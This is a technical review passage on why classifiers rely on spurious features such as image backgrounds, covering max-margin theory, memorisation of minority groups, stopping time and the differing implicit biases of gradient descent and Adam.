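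Their experiment with cats and dogs has a spurious feature that a person would probably miss. They tinted nearly all of about 18,000 training photographs blue and only about 20 green. Accuracy dropped by 20% or more on green test photographs, even though colour was unrelated to the label. In a blue photograph, 95% of the picture's brightness is in the blue channel and 5% is in the green, and in a green photograph the proportions are reversed. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one therefore gives the picture in a blue photograph and its negative in a green one. A weighted sum of these differences that separates cats from dogs in blue photographs will tend to give the opposite answer in green ones, so it is a spurious feature with a tiny minority group. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes a linear classifier, and the model was a neural network. The drop became smaller when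 they tinted 10% of the photographs green, as the theorem would suggest.

The camera-fault experiment violates the fifth constraint. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to the last colour channel of every CIFAR10 image, regardless of class, and made the line brighter at test time. Accuracy fell by 27% or more. The last channel held only a faint copy of the photograph beneath the line, but the network had still learned to use it. When they erased that copy, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. This control is good evidence that combining the picture and the line in one channel caused the failure.

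They also trained a linear classifier to separate lower from higher levels of obesity, using a table of people's habits and measurements. In the original data, use of public transport was barely related to the label, and a max-margin classifier got every test example right. They then sampled a training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new classifier scored 99.5% on test examples where public transport agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. The weight on public transport was only 12% of the length of the weight vector, but this was 15 times its share in the first classifier.

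The norm needed without the public transport feature again grew with the number of examples, but this illustration of the theorem is less clean because the data break the third constraint. The table records each person's preferred transport in five columns, for car, motorbike, bicycle, public transport and walking. Anyone with zeros in the four columns other than public transport must use public transport. The main features therefore contain the spurious one, and a classifier trained without the public transport column could still reconstruct it.

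### Why the norm grows

Nagarajan and colleagues take the growing norm as an observation and don't explain it. They suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. A short argument supports this for boundaries through the origin. If a new example x already scores at least 1, the max-margin weights stay as they are. If it scores s < 1, the weight vector must change by at least (1 − s)/‖x‖ to bring the score up to 1. Because the old vector was the shortest one that met the old requirements, the squared norm rises by at least the square of this change:

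‖w_new‖² ≥ ‖w_old‖² + (1 − s)²/‖x‖²

The norm therefore grows whenever a new example falls inside the old margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Liang and Recht (2021), in *Interpolating Classifiers Make Few Mistakes*, proved a formula for this growth in minimum-norm classifiers that must give every example a score of exactly 1. Each new example raises the squared norm by the old classifier's squared error on that example, divided by the squared distance from the example to the span of the earlier ones.

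Whether more data would help depends on how fast the norm grows on real data. Suppose 1% of the examples belong to the minority group. If the norm grew as the square root of the number of examples, the ratio would be 0.1 at every dataset size, and the classifier would keep relying on the spurious feature. If the norm grew as the logarithm, the ratio would be 0.5 with 10,000 examples and 0.75 with 100 million, so the skew would gradually fade.

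In theory, the norm of a classifier can grow at very different rates as the number of examples increases. Liang and Recht describe several plausible kinds of data for which the norm of their classifiers stays bounded or grows more slowly than the number of examples. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) proved that the norm grows nearly exponentially for classifiers built on smooth kernels, which are linear classifiers in a very large space of features. However, the proof requires noisy labels, so it doesn't apply when the main features determine the label.

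Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) found in *Universality of max-margin classifiers* that, in high dimensions, the number of margin points is proportional to the number of examples, including for random features like those in the digit experiment. A new example raises the norm only if it becomes a margin point, so their finding suggests that a steady share of new examples raises the norm. But their result is for the case where the number of features grows with the number of examples, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues held the number of features at 50,000.

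No one seems to have published measurements of this growth in the norm on the representations of modern pretrained networks. A simple test would be to fit a max-margin classifier to larger and larger subsets of a network's outputs and record its norm. Later papers mostly examine how classifiers fit the minority group rather than how the norm grows. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks memorise minority examples in a small set of neurons that hardly affect the majority group. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, generated 1,000 training examples, about 10% of them in the minority group, and added varying numbers of pure noise features. With enough noise features, the classifier used them to fit the minority group and used the spurious feature to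 classify the rest. Both results fit the account of Nagarajan and colleagues, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) still cites to explain why ordinary classifiers overfit minority examples.

### How far the claim of necessity reaches

Nagarajan and colleagues also argue the converse, that linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature in an easy-to-learn task with neither geometric skew nor statistical skew (an imbalance in group sizes that affects gradient descent before it reaches the max-margin classifier). For the max-margin classifier, this follows from the upper bound, which is zero when the two norms are equal.

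But a difference between the norms doesn't guarantee that the classifier relies on the spurious feature. Suppose there are two main features followed by the spurious one, and the data, after multiplying by the labels, are one majority example (1, 1, B) and one minority example (1, −1, −B). Without the spurious feature, fitting the minority example alone takes a norm of 0.71, and fitting both takes a norm of 1. Yet the spurious contributions cancel when the two margin constraints are added, so the max-margin weights are (1, 0, 0). A skew forces the classifier to use the spurious feature only when the skew is large enough for the lower bound to apply.

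Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other kinds of failure outside the easy-to-learn tasks. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled spurious correlations, studies two kinds that reduce accuracy even when the groups are perfectly balanced. It describes geometric skew as an imbalance between groups, which is a little too simple because fitting groups of equal size can still require very different norms.

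Networks can also fail without either skew. In a control experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues copied each of 5,000 CIFAR10 images ten times, once with each of the ten line patterns. The line then carried no information about the class, and the same images appeared with every pattern. A ResNet trained on these copies still lost some accuracy when they changed the lines at test time. They suspect the cause is how networks learn their features, which a theorem about fixed features doesn't cover.

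## When does the spurious feature outweigh the main feature?

As the bird example showed, a small positive weight on the spurious feature doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Puli and colleagues raise this as an objection to the explanation based on geometric skew. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples with 200 features each. The classifier gave the spurious feature a positive weight and still classified every test example correctly, even though the test data reversed the correlation.

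Nagarajan and colleagues bounded the size of the spurious weight as well as establishing its sign, so the objection isn't entirely fair to them. But their theorem treats every feature except the spurious one as a main feature, including those that carry no information about the label. If most of the remaining weight lies on these uninformative features, a modest spurious weight can outweigh the features that describe the bird.

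### A perfect main feature among noise

To separate these cases, Puli and colleagues give each example d features:

x = [Bz, y, noise]

The main feature is the label y, which is +1 or −1, so it predicts the label perfectly. The spurious feature is B times z, where z is also +1 or −1 and equals y in a fraction ρ of the examples. The other d − 2 features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In a photograph, they might correspond to ripples and leaves that differ from one picture to the next.

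A linear classifier has a weight w_main on the main feature, a weight w_sp on the spurious one and further weights on the noise. On a new example, it gives the correct class a score of

w_main + B·w_sp + noise, if the example belongs to the majority

w_main − B·w_sp + noise, if it belongs to the minority

The noise in a new example is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so accuracy on new minority examples drops below 50% exactly when B·w_sp is greater than w_main. Puli and colleagues use this test, which is stricter than checking whether w_sp is positive.

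### The price of memorising the minority

The main feature alone needs a weight of 1 to give every example a score of 1, so the squared norm of the weights is 1. The spurious feature can give most examples the same score with a much smaller weight. Take n = 1,000 training examples, of which k = 10 belong to the minority, with d = 1,000 and B = 10. A spurious weight of 0.1 gives all 990 majority examples a score of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the squared norm. More generally, Holstege and colleagues show that max-margin training favours directions in which the data vary widely.

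The same weight gives the ten minority examples a score of −1, so each score must rise by 2 to reach 1. Each example has its own noise vector, with a squared length of about 1,000. Adding 2/1,000 of a minority example's noise vector to the weights (with the sign of its label) raises that example's score by 2 and adds 0.004 to the squared norm. Doing this for all ten adds 0.04, which brings the squared norm to 0.05, so the margin grows from 1 to about 4.5.

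The classifier has now memorised the ten minority training examples. It gets them right because of details that no new example shares, and it would misclassify most new minority examples.

This calculation treats the noise vectors as perpendicular, but random vectors overlap slightly, so the noise weights shift each majority example's score up or down, typically by 0.2. About half of the majority examples then fall below the required score of 1. Larger weights can fix this. Suppose the spurious feature contributes 2.33 to each majority score and the noise contributes 3.33 to each minority score. The typical shift is then 0.33, and a majority example would need a downward shift four times that size to fall below 1, which is unlikely to happen to any of the 990. Each minority example still scores 3.33 − 2.33 = 1. The squared norm rises to about 0.17, still well below 1.

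Classifiers that rely mostly on the main feature can also use noise to reduce their squared norm below 1. Puli and colleagues derive a lower bound on the squared norm of every classifier for which w_main is at least B·w_sp. Here that bound is about 0.2, slightly above the estimated squared norm of the spurious route. This comparison is a rough estimate, not a proof, and it overstates the norm the spurious route needs, because a better choice of noise weights would reduce the majority examples' margins less.

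A classifier can also mix the two features. Suppose the spurious feature supplies a share q of each majority score and the main feature supplies the rest. Minority examples then need 2q from the noise, and if we again ignore overlaps,

squared norm = (1 − q)² + q²/B² + 4q²k/d

This is smallest at q = 1/(1 + 1/B² + 4k/d). The spurious feature therefore supplies more than half of the score when

1/B² + 4k/d < 1

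The term 1/B² is the squared weight norm needed to use the spurious feature, and 4k/d is the squared norm needed to memorise the minority. In the example they add up to 0.05. Because overlaps increase the norm needed for memorisation, the sum generally has to be well below 1 before the spurious feature outweighs the main feature.

### The theorem and its constants

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes the comparison rigorous. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for any n above N₀, the max-margin classifier has B·w_sp > w_main with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) when three conditions hold:

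- the minority is small, with 0 < k < n/10
- there are enough features to memorise it, with d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)
- the spurious feature is large, with B > C₂ √(d/k)

The proof constructs a classifier that relies more on the spurious feature, like the example above, and computes its squared norm. It then compares this with the lower bound on the squared norm of any classifier that relies at least as much on the main feature. Under the three conditions, the constructed classifier's squared norm is below that bound, so the classifier with the smallest norm must rely more on the spurious feature.

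Memorisation works in high dimensions because adding up the minority's noise vectors raises each minority example's score in proportion to d, while the accidental effect on any other example grows only in proportion to √d. The condition on B keeps the squared weight norm needed to use the spurious feature, about 1/B², below roughly half of that needed for memorisation.

In the proof, C₂ is about 0.7, but C₁ is about 5.6 million. With 1,000 training examples and ten in the minority, the theorem would require around 450 million features, whereas the rough estimate requires only 1,000. The theorem establishes that the effect exists but gives little idea of when to expect it in practice.

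Many earlier papers blamed overparameterisation, which means having more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Puli and colleagues derive a corollary that applies even when the model has fewer parameters than there are examples. If d = τn for some τ between 0 and 1, the spurious feature still outweighs the main one, provided that k is below both n/10 and τn/(C₁ log 3n). With the published constants, this condition allows a minority example only if there are more than 100 million training examples. The idea behind the corollary is more plausible than those constants suggest. With 1,000 examples, 500 features, a minority of ten and B = 10, the two penalties add up to only 0.09.

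### What the simulation shows

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model by gradient descent on 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and ρ = 0.9. They tested it on 1,000 examples with ρ = 0.1, so most backgrounds disagreed with the label. The model classified every training example correctly but scored less than 40% on the test set, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy was about 90% on majority test examples and about 30% on minority ones. The loss on minority training examples still approached zero, as it would if the model had memorised them.

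This result has been attributed to the max-margin classifier, but that is doubtful. About 100 of the training examples belong to the minority, and only 300 features are available to memorise them. Relying on the spurious feature and memorising these examples would take a squared norm of 1/100 + 400/300, or about 1.34. Using the main feature alone takes only 1, so the main feature should win. Overlaps strengthen this conclusion. An estimate based on Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for random Gaussian vectors, gives a squared norm of about 1.6 for the shortest classifier in which the spurious feature outweighs the main one. The true max-margin classifier should therefore classify nearly all test examples correctly.

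More likely, training had not come close to the max-margin classifier. The final training loss of around one billionth doesn't rule this out, since any separating direction can reach a loss that small. Gradient descent also starts far from the main feature, since its first step from zero weights adds 80 times as much to a majority example's score through the spurious feature as through the main one.

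This would also explain the perfect accuracy with 200 features. When backgrounds agree with the label 90% of the time, separating 1,000 examples without the main feature takes about 256 features, according to a standard formula. A classifier with 200 features therefore has to use the main feature to fit the training set, while one with 300 can fit it without the main feature. With 300, gradient descent seems to have found a solution of that kind first.

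The problem also appeared in two further experiments by Puli and colleagues. With d = 800, a very small penalty on the length of the weights raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse than no penalty. The researchers suggest that a tight limit on length pushes the model towards the features that need the smallest weights, and here the spurious feature needs only a small weight. A two-layer neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with d = 100, still had test accuracy below 40% after 40,000 passes.

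### Larger models and minority groups

If memorisation lets a classifier do without the main feature, a larger model might do worse on the minority because it can memorise more. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in models trained with every group weighted equally in the loss.

For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed pretrained network and turned the output into random features, as in the digit experiment. They then fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 of these features. They also generated an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples with 100 main and 100 spurious features, and used the same kind of classifier.

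| Dataset | Model with the best worst-group test accuracy | Its worst-group test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy of models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Network of width 1 | 74.4% | Below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Artificial data | A model too small to fit all the training data | 71.5% | About 45% for very large models |

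Average test accuracy improved with model size on all three datasets, but the large models made the most mistakes on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds over land, even though they had fitted all of those examples in training. The small models could not memorise everything, and because the loss gave the minority as much weight as the majority, using only the background would have produced a high loss.

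Sagawa and colleagues then used the artificial data to find out when size hurts. They varied two properties of the data:

- **The majority fraction.** In the main experiment, 90% of the examples belonged to the majority. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did better on the worst group than any of the small ones.
- **The spurious-core information ratio.** This is the variance of the noise in the main features divided by the variance of the noise in the spurious ones. A high ratio means that the background is easier to read than the bird. The ratio was 100 in the main experiment, and small models did better than large ones only when it was at least 1.

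With the spurious features replaced by pure noise, larger models no longer did worse on the minority. This is good evidence that the spurious features caused the decline, at least in the artificial data.

### Memorising as little as possible

Sagawa and colleagues explain these results with a linear model similar to the one Puli and colleagues later used. The label and the background are each coded as +1 or −1. Each example has one main feature, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the label, one spurious feature, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the background, and N noise features. The noise vector has roughly the same length however large N is. When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a classifier can memorise one example with little effect on its predictions for the others.

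The spurious feature can outweigh the main feature mainly because the main feature is unreliable. If the main feature's variance is 1, it has the wrong sign in about 16% of the examples. A classifier that uses only the main feature must memorise those examples, along with others whose scores are too low, so its squared norm grows in proportion to the size of the training set. A classifier that uses a nearly noise-free spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, so its squared norm grows only with the size of the minority. When the minority is small enough, the second classifier has the smaller norm, and max-margin training selects it.

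The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, making up at most one example in 2,001, so the training set must contain at least 200,100 examples. If the main feature has a variance of 1, it will have the wrong sign in about 31,800 of them. The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature varies very little and that the noise vectors aren't too long. If the number of noise features, N, is large enough, the max-margin classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of some group with high probability. Without any noise features, a classifier trained with equal weight on each group classifies more than three quarters of every group correctly, in the limit of a very large training set and no noise in the spurious feature.

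Equal weighting doesn't rescue the large model, because it has no effect on the max-margin classifier once the training data are separable.

The two theories therefore explain different failures. In Sagawa and colleagues' setup, the main and spurious features have the same average size, and max-margin training prefers the spurious one because relying on it leaves fewer examples to memorise. If their main feature had no noise, the model could use it to give every example a score of 1 without memorising any, and training would prefer it. In Puli and colleagues' setup, the main feature needs no memorisation, but training prefers the spurious one because it is so much larger. If B were 1, the spurious feature would need as much weight as the main feature, before counting any weight used for memorisation.

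Puli and colleagues object that the earlier model can't explain shortcuts when the main feature is perfect, because in that model the background supplies information that the noisy main feature lacks. They are right, but the noisy case may describe the Waterbirds experiment better, since the fixed network's output may not have identified every bird perfectly.

### Does size hurt in ordinary training?

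Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group when training gave every group equal weight. Under ordinary training, their models did poorly on that group at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) examined ordinary training across a wider range of networks. It found that larger networks trained from scratch did no worse on the worst group, and that pretrained networks improved consistently with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

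These findings show that extra capacity isn't always harmful. They don't directly contradict the earlier ones, since ordinary training does little to make a small model fit the minority. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical study, similarly finds that more parameters generally improve or stabilise performance on the minority in a model with two groups. But that model predicts a continuous quantity rather than a class, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to it.

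*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tunes whole pretrained networks of different sizes after balancing the classes but not the groups. Worst-group accuracy often rose with size, and on Waterbirds balancing the classes made the trend much more favourable. One possible reason is that larger pretrained networks represent the bird more accurately, which would lower the information ratio and leave less to memorise. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of capacity, because a larger pretrained network usually has both better features and more room to memorise.

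### Testing the role of memorisation

A cleaner test is to vary the capacity to memorise while keeping the main and spurious features fixed. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) did this with artificial data. The spurious feature, the background, agreed with the label 90% of the time and was five times as large as the main feature. Without noise features, the model learned the background first. Its remaining errors on the minority, where the background disagreed with the label, then pushed it to use the main feature, and it did well on new minority examples. With noise features added, the model again learned the background first, but then used the noise to fit the minority. Its training loss reached zero, so nothing pushed it towards the main feature.

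They conclude that the harm from a spurious correlation comes from its combination with memorisation. This can't be true in general, because in the bird example with features (1, 2) and (5, −2), the max-margin classifier misclassified a hard-to-recognise waterbird over land even though the data contained no noise. The conclusion is more convincing when the main feature has the same size in every example, because the clean classifier then has the largest margin until noise is added.

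Bayat and colleagues also give a theorem for linear models, in which a classifier with noise features can fit every training example but predict the background instead of the label on new ones. One condition is that the number of noise features, d, be much larger than the logarithm of the number of training examples, n. That can't be enough, because a linear classifier with far fewer weights than training examples performs about equally well on those examples and on new ones from the same source, so it can't memorise a fixed fraction of a growing training set. Memorising that fraction requires the number of noise features to grow roughly in proportion to n. The theorem's other claim, that accuracy is perfect without noise features, also requires the main feature itself to be almost free of noise.

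Holstege and colleagues' 2026 experiment with added pure noise features supports the basic account. But like Bayat and colleagues, they used data designed to contain features that a model could use for memorising.

Photographs are harder to test because nobody can label some of a network's features as noise. A common substitute is to track the loss on each example and treat a high loss as a sign that the network will have to memorise it. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show why this can mislead. They analyse a very wide network, which behaves approximately like a linear model with fixed features, and assign a strength β_s to the spurious feature and β_c to the main one. If α is the majority fraction and

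β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

then early in training the expected score is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. A high loss then reveals an unusual background and doesn't distinguish an ordinary gull from one that is hard to recognise. Their measurements on a network trained on Waterbirds fit this account. For landbirds over land, the output produced by the background alone settled much faster than the output produced by the bird alone.

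*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also studies which feature training favours, but in a setting where the label depends on an exclusive-or of two inputs, which no linear classifier can compute. Neither paper tests whether the network would use the main feature if it could not memorise the minority examples.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* comes closer, because it examines a network that has already fitted the minority. The experiment removes individual channels from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and measures how accuracy on each group of training photographs changes. The few channels that matter mainly for the minority may hold memorised details, but they might also detect something useful, such as the shape of a waterbird when no water is visible. Memorised details and useful features both raise accuracy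 on the training photographs, so measuring it can't show which explanation is right.

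## How do stopping time and the choice of optimiser change the result?

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier slowly, so the weights can favour the background when training stops, even if the max-margin classifier ignores it. Many people also train with other optimisers, such as Adam or Muon, which maximise a different kind of margin.

### What the first steps leave behind

The max-margin classifier for the four-point dataset gives the background no weight, so the dataset isolates the effect of stopping early. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 examples from this dataset with B = 1, so each feature was +1 or −1. The background's share of the weight vector seemed to level off above zero, and at a higher value when p, the fraction of backgrounds that agree with the label, was larger.

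The background gains most of its weight early in training. When all the weights are zero, every example has the same score, so the first step follows the plain average of the signed points. With p = 0.9, that average is 1 for the main feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the background. This is the statistical skew, which comes only from the sizes of the two groups.

With the exponential loss and very small steps, we can work out the later weights exactly. Let a be the main weight and c the spurious weight. A majority example then scores u = a + c, a minority example scores v = a − c, and the loss is 0.9e^(−u) + 0.1e^(−v). Under gradient descent the two scores change at the rates

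du/dt = 1.8e^(−u) and dv/dt = 0.2e^(−v)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. Each equation contains only one of the scores. Starting from zero, the solutions are

u = ln(1 + 1.8t) and v = ln(1 + 0.2t)

The main weight is half the sum of these scores, and the spurious weight is half their difference. For large t,

a ≈ ½ ln(1.8t × 0.2t) = ln(0.6t)

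c ≈ ½ ln(1.8t / 0.2t) = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10

| Time t | Main weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight divided by main weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight stops at 1.10 because the two groups' contributions to its gradient then cancel. The majority has nine times as many examples, but each minority example scores 2.2 lower and therefore contributes nine times as much to the gradient. Further training keeps this weight and increases the main weight, but so slowly that the ratio of the spurious weight to the main weight would not reach 0.01 until t was around 10⁴⁸. With the learning rate of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used, even t = 100 takes 100,000 steps.

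Training with the logistic loss gives almost the same behaviour. The spurious weight briefly overshoots, reaching about 1.14 at t = 100, and then settles towards the same limit.

### When the leftover weight causes mistakes

In this example, the leftover weight doesn't cause any mistakes on the four points, because the minority score, ln(1 + 0.2t), is positive as soon as training begins. Reversing the correlation at test time doesn't expose the problem either, because the test set still contains only these four points.

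The classifier can make mistakes when the background is stronger than it was in training. A waterbird over land at (1, −k) gets a score of a − kc, so the classifier misclassifies it when k is larger than a/c. That threshold is 3.8 at t = 100 and 7.9 at t = 10,000, so a bird with k = 5 is misclassified if training stops at the earlier time but not at the later one. The classifier can also misclassify a bird that is much harder to recognise than any in the training set. At t = 100, it does so for a waterbird at (0.2, −1).

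If B is larger in training, the minority points can start on the wrong side too. The first step gives them a score proportional to 1 − 0.8B², which is negative when B is above about 1.12. With B = 10, the background's contribution to the scores rises to about 1.10 almost at once, and the main weight doesn't overtake it until t ≈ 3.3. If training stops before then, the classifier gets every minority point wrong. The time needed increases as the minority gets rarer, to about 45 when p = 0.99 and about 480 when p = 0.999.

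The simulation by Puli and colleagues used the same B and p, but the wait was far longer, probably because the model could fit the minority with noise features instead.

### The general theorem

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends the result to any easy-to-learn task, with any number of main features, as long as the data have no geometric skew. It compares the spurious feature's contribution to an example's score with that of the main features. In its informal version, for continuous-time gradient descent on the exponential loss,

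Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ B·w_sp(t) / |w_main(t)·x_main| ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t )

Ω and O mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors once t is large. Both numerators are zero at p = 0.5, because the background is then unrelated to the label, and they rise to 0.38 and 2.20 at p = 0.9. A stronger correlation therefore slows convergence, but the dependence on time remains 1/ln t.

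The two limits move apart as the correlation approaches 100%, because the numerator of the upper limit grows without bound while that of the lower limit never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The exact solution for four points contains ½ ln[p/(1 − p)], so the upper limit describes that case better.

In the full version, no geometric skew means that the main features have exactly the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set. Real data rarely meet this condition. The full lower bound also depends on B and on the largest score that the max-margin classifier gives to a training example. The bound is weaker when the spurious feature is small, as expected, because gradient descent then takes longer to learn the feature.

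The spurious weight stops growing when the two groups' gradients on it cancel, so its contribution to a score never exceeds ½ ln[p/(1 − p)]. The main features' contribution grows like ln t, by the convergence theorem of Soudry and colleagues. The limit on the spurious contribution is only 2.3 when p = 0.99 and 3.5 when p = 0.999. Without a geometric skew, every training example is classified correctly once the main features contribute more than this limit to its score. Statistical skew by itself is therefore a fairly mild problem for a linear classifier that trains for long enough, unless the background changes in strength.

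### Copying the majority

Neural networks are usually trained on data with both skews. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with a statistical skew and no geometric one. They took 30,000 handwritten digits, in the same two classes as before, and made two versions of each image, one with an added colour channel that agreed with the label and one with a colour channel that disagreed. These 60,000 images formed a control set with neither skew.

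They then duplicated the images whose added channel agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which enlarged the set to 330,000 images. Duplicates don't move a max-margin boundary, so this step changes only the statistical skew. When they changed the strength of the added channel and made it disagree with the label, a fully connected network trained on the larger set lost more accuracy than one trained on the control set. A ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR10 photographs with coloured lines, where duplication increased the set from 50,000 images to 455,000.

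This 2020 experiment is a convincing test, especially because a network takes more than five times as many steps on the larger set for the same number of passes through the data. If the effect simply faded with time, those extra steps should have reduced it.

In a network, the effect might not fade. A linear classifier has only one max-margin solution, so the early steps can't change where training ends up. But a network can have many solutions that meet the corresponding conditions, and an early preference for the background could determine which one training reaches. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compares the networks after a fixed amount of training.

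### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) describe a related effect on the main feature in *Gradient Starvation*. Once the background gives a photograph a high score, that photograph contributes little to the gradient, so the bird in it has little further influence on the weights. They analyse networks that behave approximately like linear models, and say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second.

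A training set without a minority shows how strong this can be. Suppose every signed point is (1, B), so the background always agrees with the label. With the exponential loss and very small steps, the main weight is

a = ln(1 + (1 + B²)t) / (1 + B²)

At t = 1,000, the bird's weight is 6.9 if there is no background and 0.92 if B = 3. The second weight is less than a seventh of the first, even though the bird is equally informative in both cases.

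A modest minority largely prevents this. In the four-point data with p = 0.9 and B = 1, the main weight at t = 1,000 is 6.4, compared with 6.9 without a background, and the gap never exceeds 0.51. The background can't give the minority examples a high score, so they keep contributing to the gradient until the main weight has grown.

Puli and colleagues object that a key assumption in the starvation analysis fails in a simple linear case, so its theorem can't explain why a linear model relies on the spurious feature there. Their objection limits the theorem more than the mechanism, since the calculation for (1, B) doesn't need that assumption. But starvation alone doesn't explain lasting harm when a minority is present. For the harm to last, the model also needs a way to fit the minority without the main feature, such as the noise that Bayat and colleagues added in their memorisation experiment.

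### Adam measures the margin differently

Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average, so a weight with small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients.

Without its running averages, Adam would move every weight by the same amount at each step, using only the sign of the gradient. On the four-point data with B = 1 and p = 0.9, this simplified Adam first gives the background and the bird equal weight. That is a background-to-bird ratio of 1, worse than the 0.8 from gradient descent. The spurious weight still stops at about 1.10, but the main weight grows in proportion to t instead of ln t. At t = 100 the ratio is 0.011, while for gradient descent it is still 0.26. Real Adam takes smaller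 steps because its averages include older, larger gradients, but it can still reduce the effect of a statistical skew much faster than gradient descent.

In linear models, Adam also maximises a different margin. The ordinary margin is the lowest score divided by the length of the weight vector, whereas Adam's is the lowest score divided by the largest absolute weight. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend this result to a class of networks.

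An example with two waterbirds shows how the new margin affects a spurious feature. One bird is hard to recognise and appears over water, at (1, B). The other is easier to recognise and appears over land, at (M, −B), with M greater than 1. If the main weight is 1 and the spurious weight is r, their scores are 1 + Br and M − Br. Increasing r raises the hard bird's score and lowers the easy bird's, and the two are equal when r = (M − 1)/(2B). Increasing r further doesn't improve either margin.

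Under the ordinary margin, the best direction for the hard bird alone is (1, B), so r never exceeds B. Under Adam's margin, raising the spurious weight costs nothing until it is as large as the main weight, so r goes up to 1. The ratio of spurious to main weight is therefore

ordinary margin: r = min( (M − 1)/2B, B )

Adam's margin: r = min( (M − 1)/2B, 1 )

A waterbird over land is misclassified when its main number is below Br, which is shown in the last two columns of the table.

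| B | M | Ratio, ordinary margin | Ratio, Adam's margin | Lowest safe main number, ordinary | Lowest safe main number, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The middle row is the earlier bird example, where the two margins give the same classifier. Adam doubles the reliance on the background when the background is weak (first row) and cuts that reliance to a third when the background is strong (last row).

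These changes matter less in the first row than in the last. When B = 0.5, both classifiers are right about any bird at least as easy to recognise as the hard training bird, whose main number is 1. When B = 3, Adam's classifier is right about birds over land with main numbers between 3 and 9, which the other classifier gets wrong, but both still misclassify the hard bird over land. The choice of margin never affects whether the hard bird is misclassified, because both classifiers get it wrong exactly when B is above 1 and M is above 3.

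That last result depends on the background being a single number. Rotating the feature space doesn't affect the ordinary margin, but it changes which weight is largest, and therefore Adam's margin. Suppose M = 25 and the background still has a strength of 0.5, now spread evenly over 16 numbers of 0.125 each. Under the ordinary margin, the background still contributes a quarter as much as the bird to the hard waterbird's score. Adam can give all 16 numbers a weight of 1, so the background contributes 2, twice as much as the bird. The hard waterbird over land then gets a score of −1. The bird would benefit in the same way if its information were also spread over many numbers. Whether Adam favours the bird therefore depends partly on how the input represents each feature.

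Gronich and Vardi assume that multiplying all of a network's parameters by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant. They also assume that the learning rate shrinks over time and that the network is smooth, which excludes the standard ReLU activation but allows its square. The direction of the parameters must also converge while every training example is classified correctly. Under these assumptions, training reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, though another point may have a larger margin. The relevant weights include those in hidden layers, so the formula for r doesn't apply directly to the features of a photograph.

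Which margin Adam maximises may also depend on when training stops. In practice, Adam adds a small constant to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi leave this constant out. They note that earlier work which kept it found that Adam maximises the ordinary margin instead, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates. They argue that the constant stays negligible throughout typical training runs. Adam's own margin may therefore describe real runs better, even if Adam would maximise the ordinary margin given unlimited time.

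### Adam against SGD on the benchmarks

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a classifier must label online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

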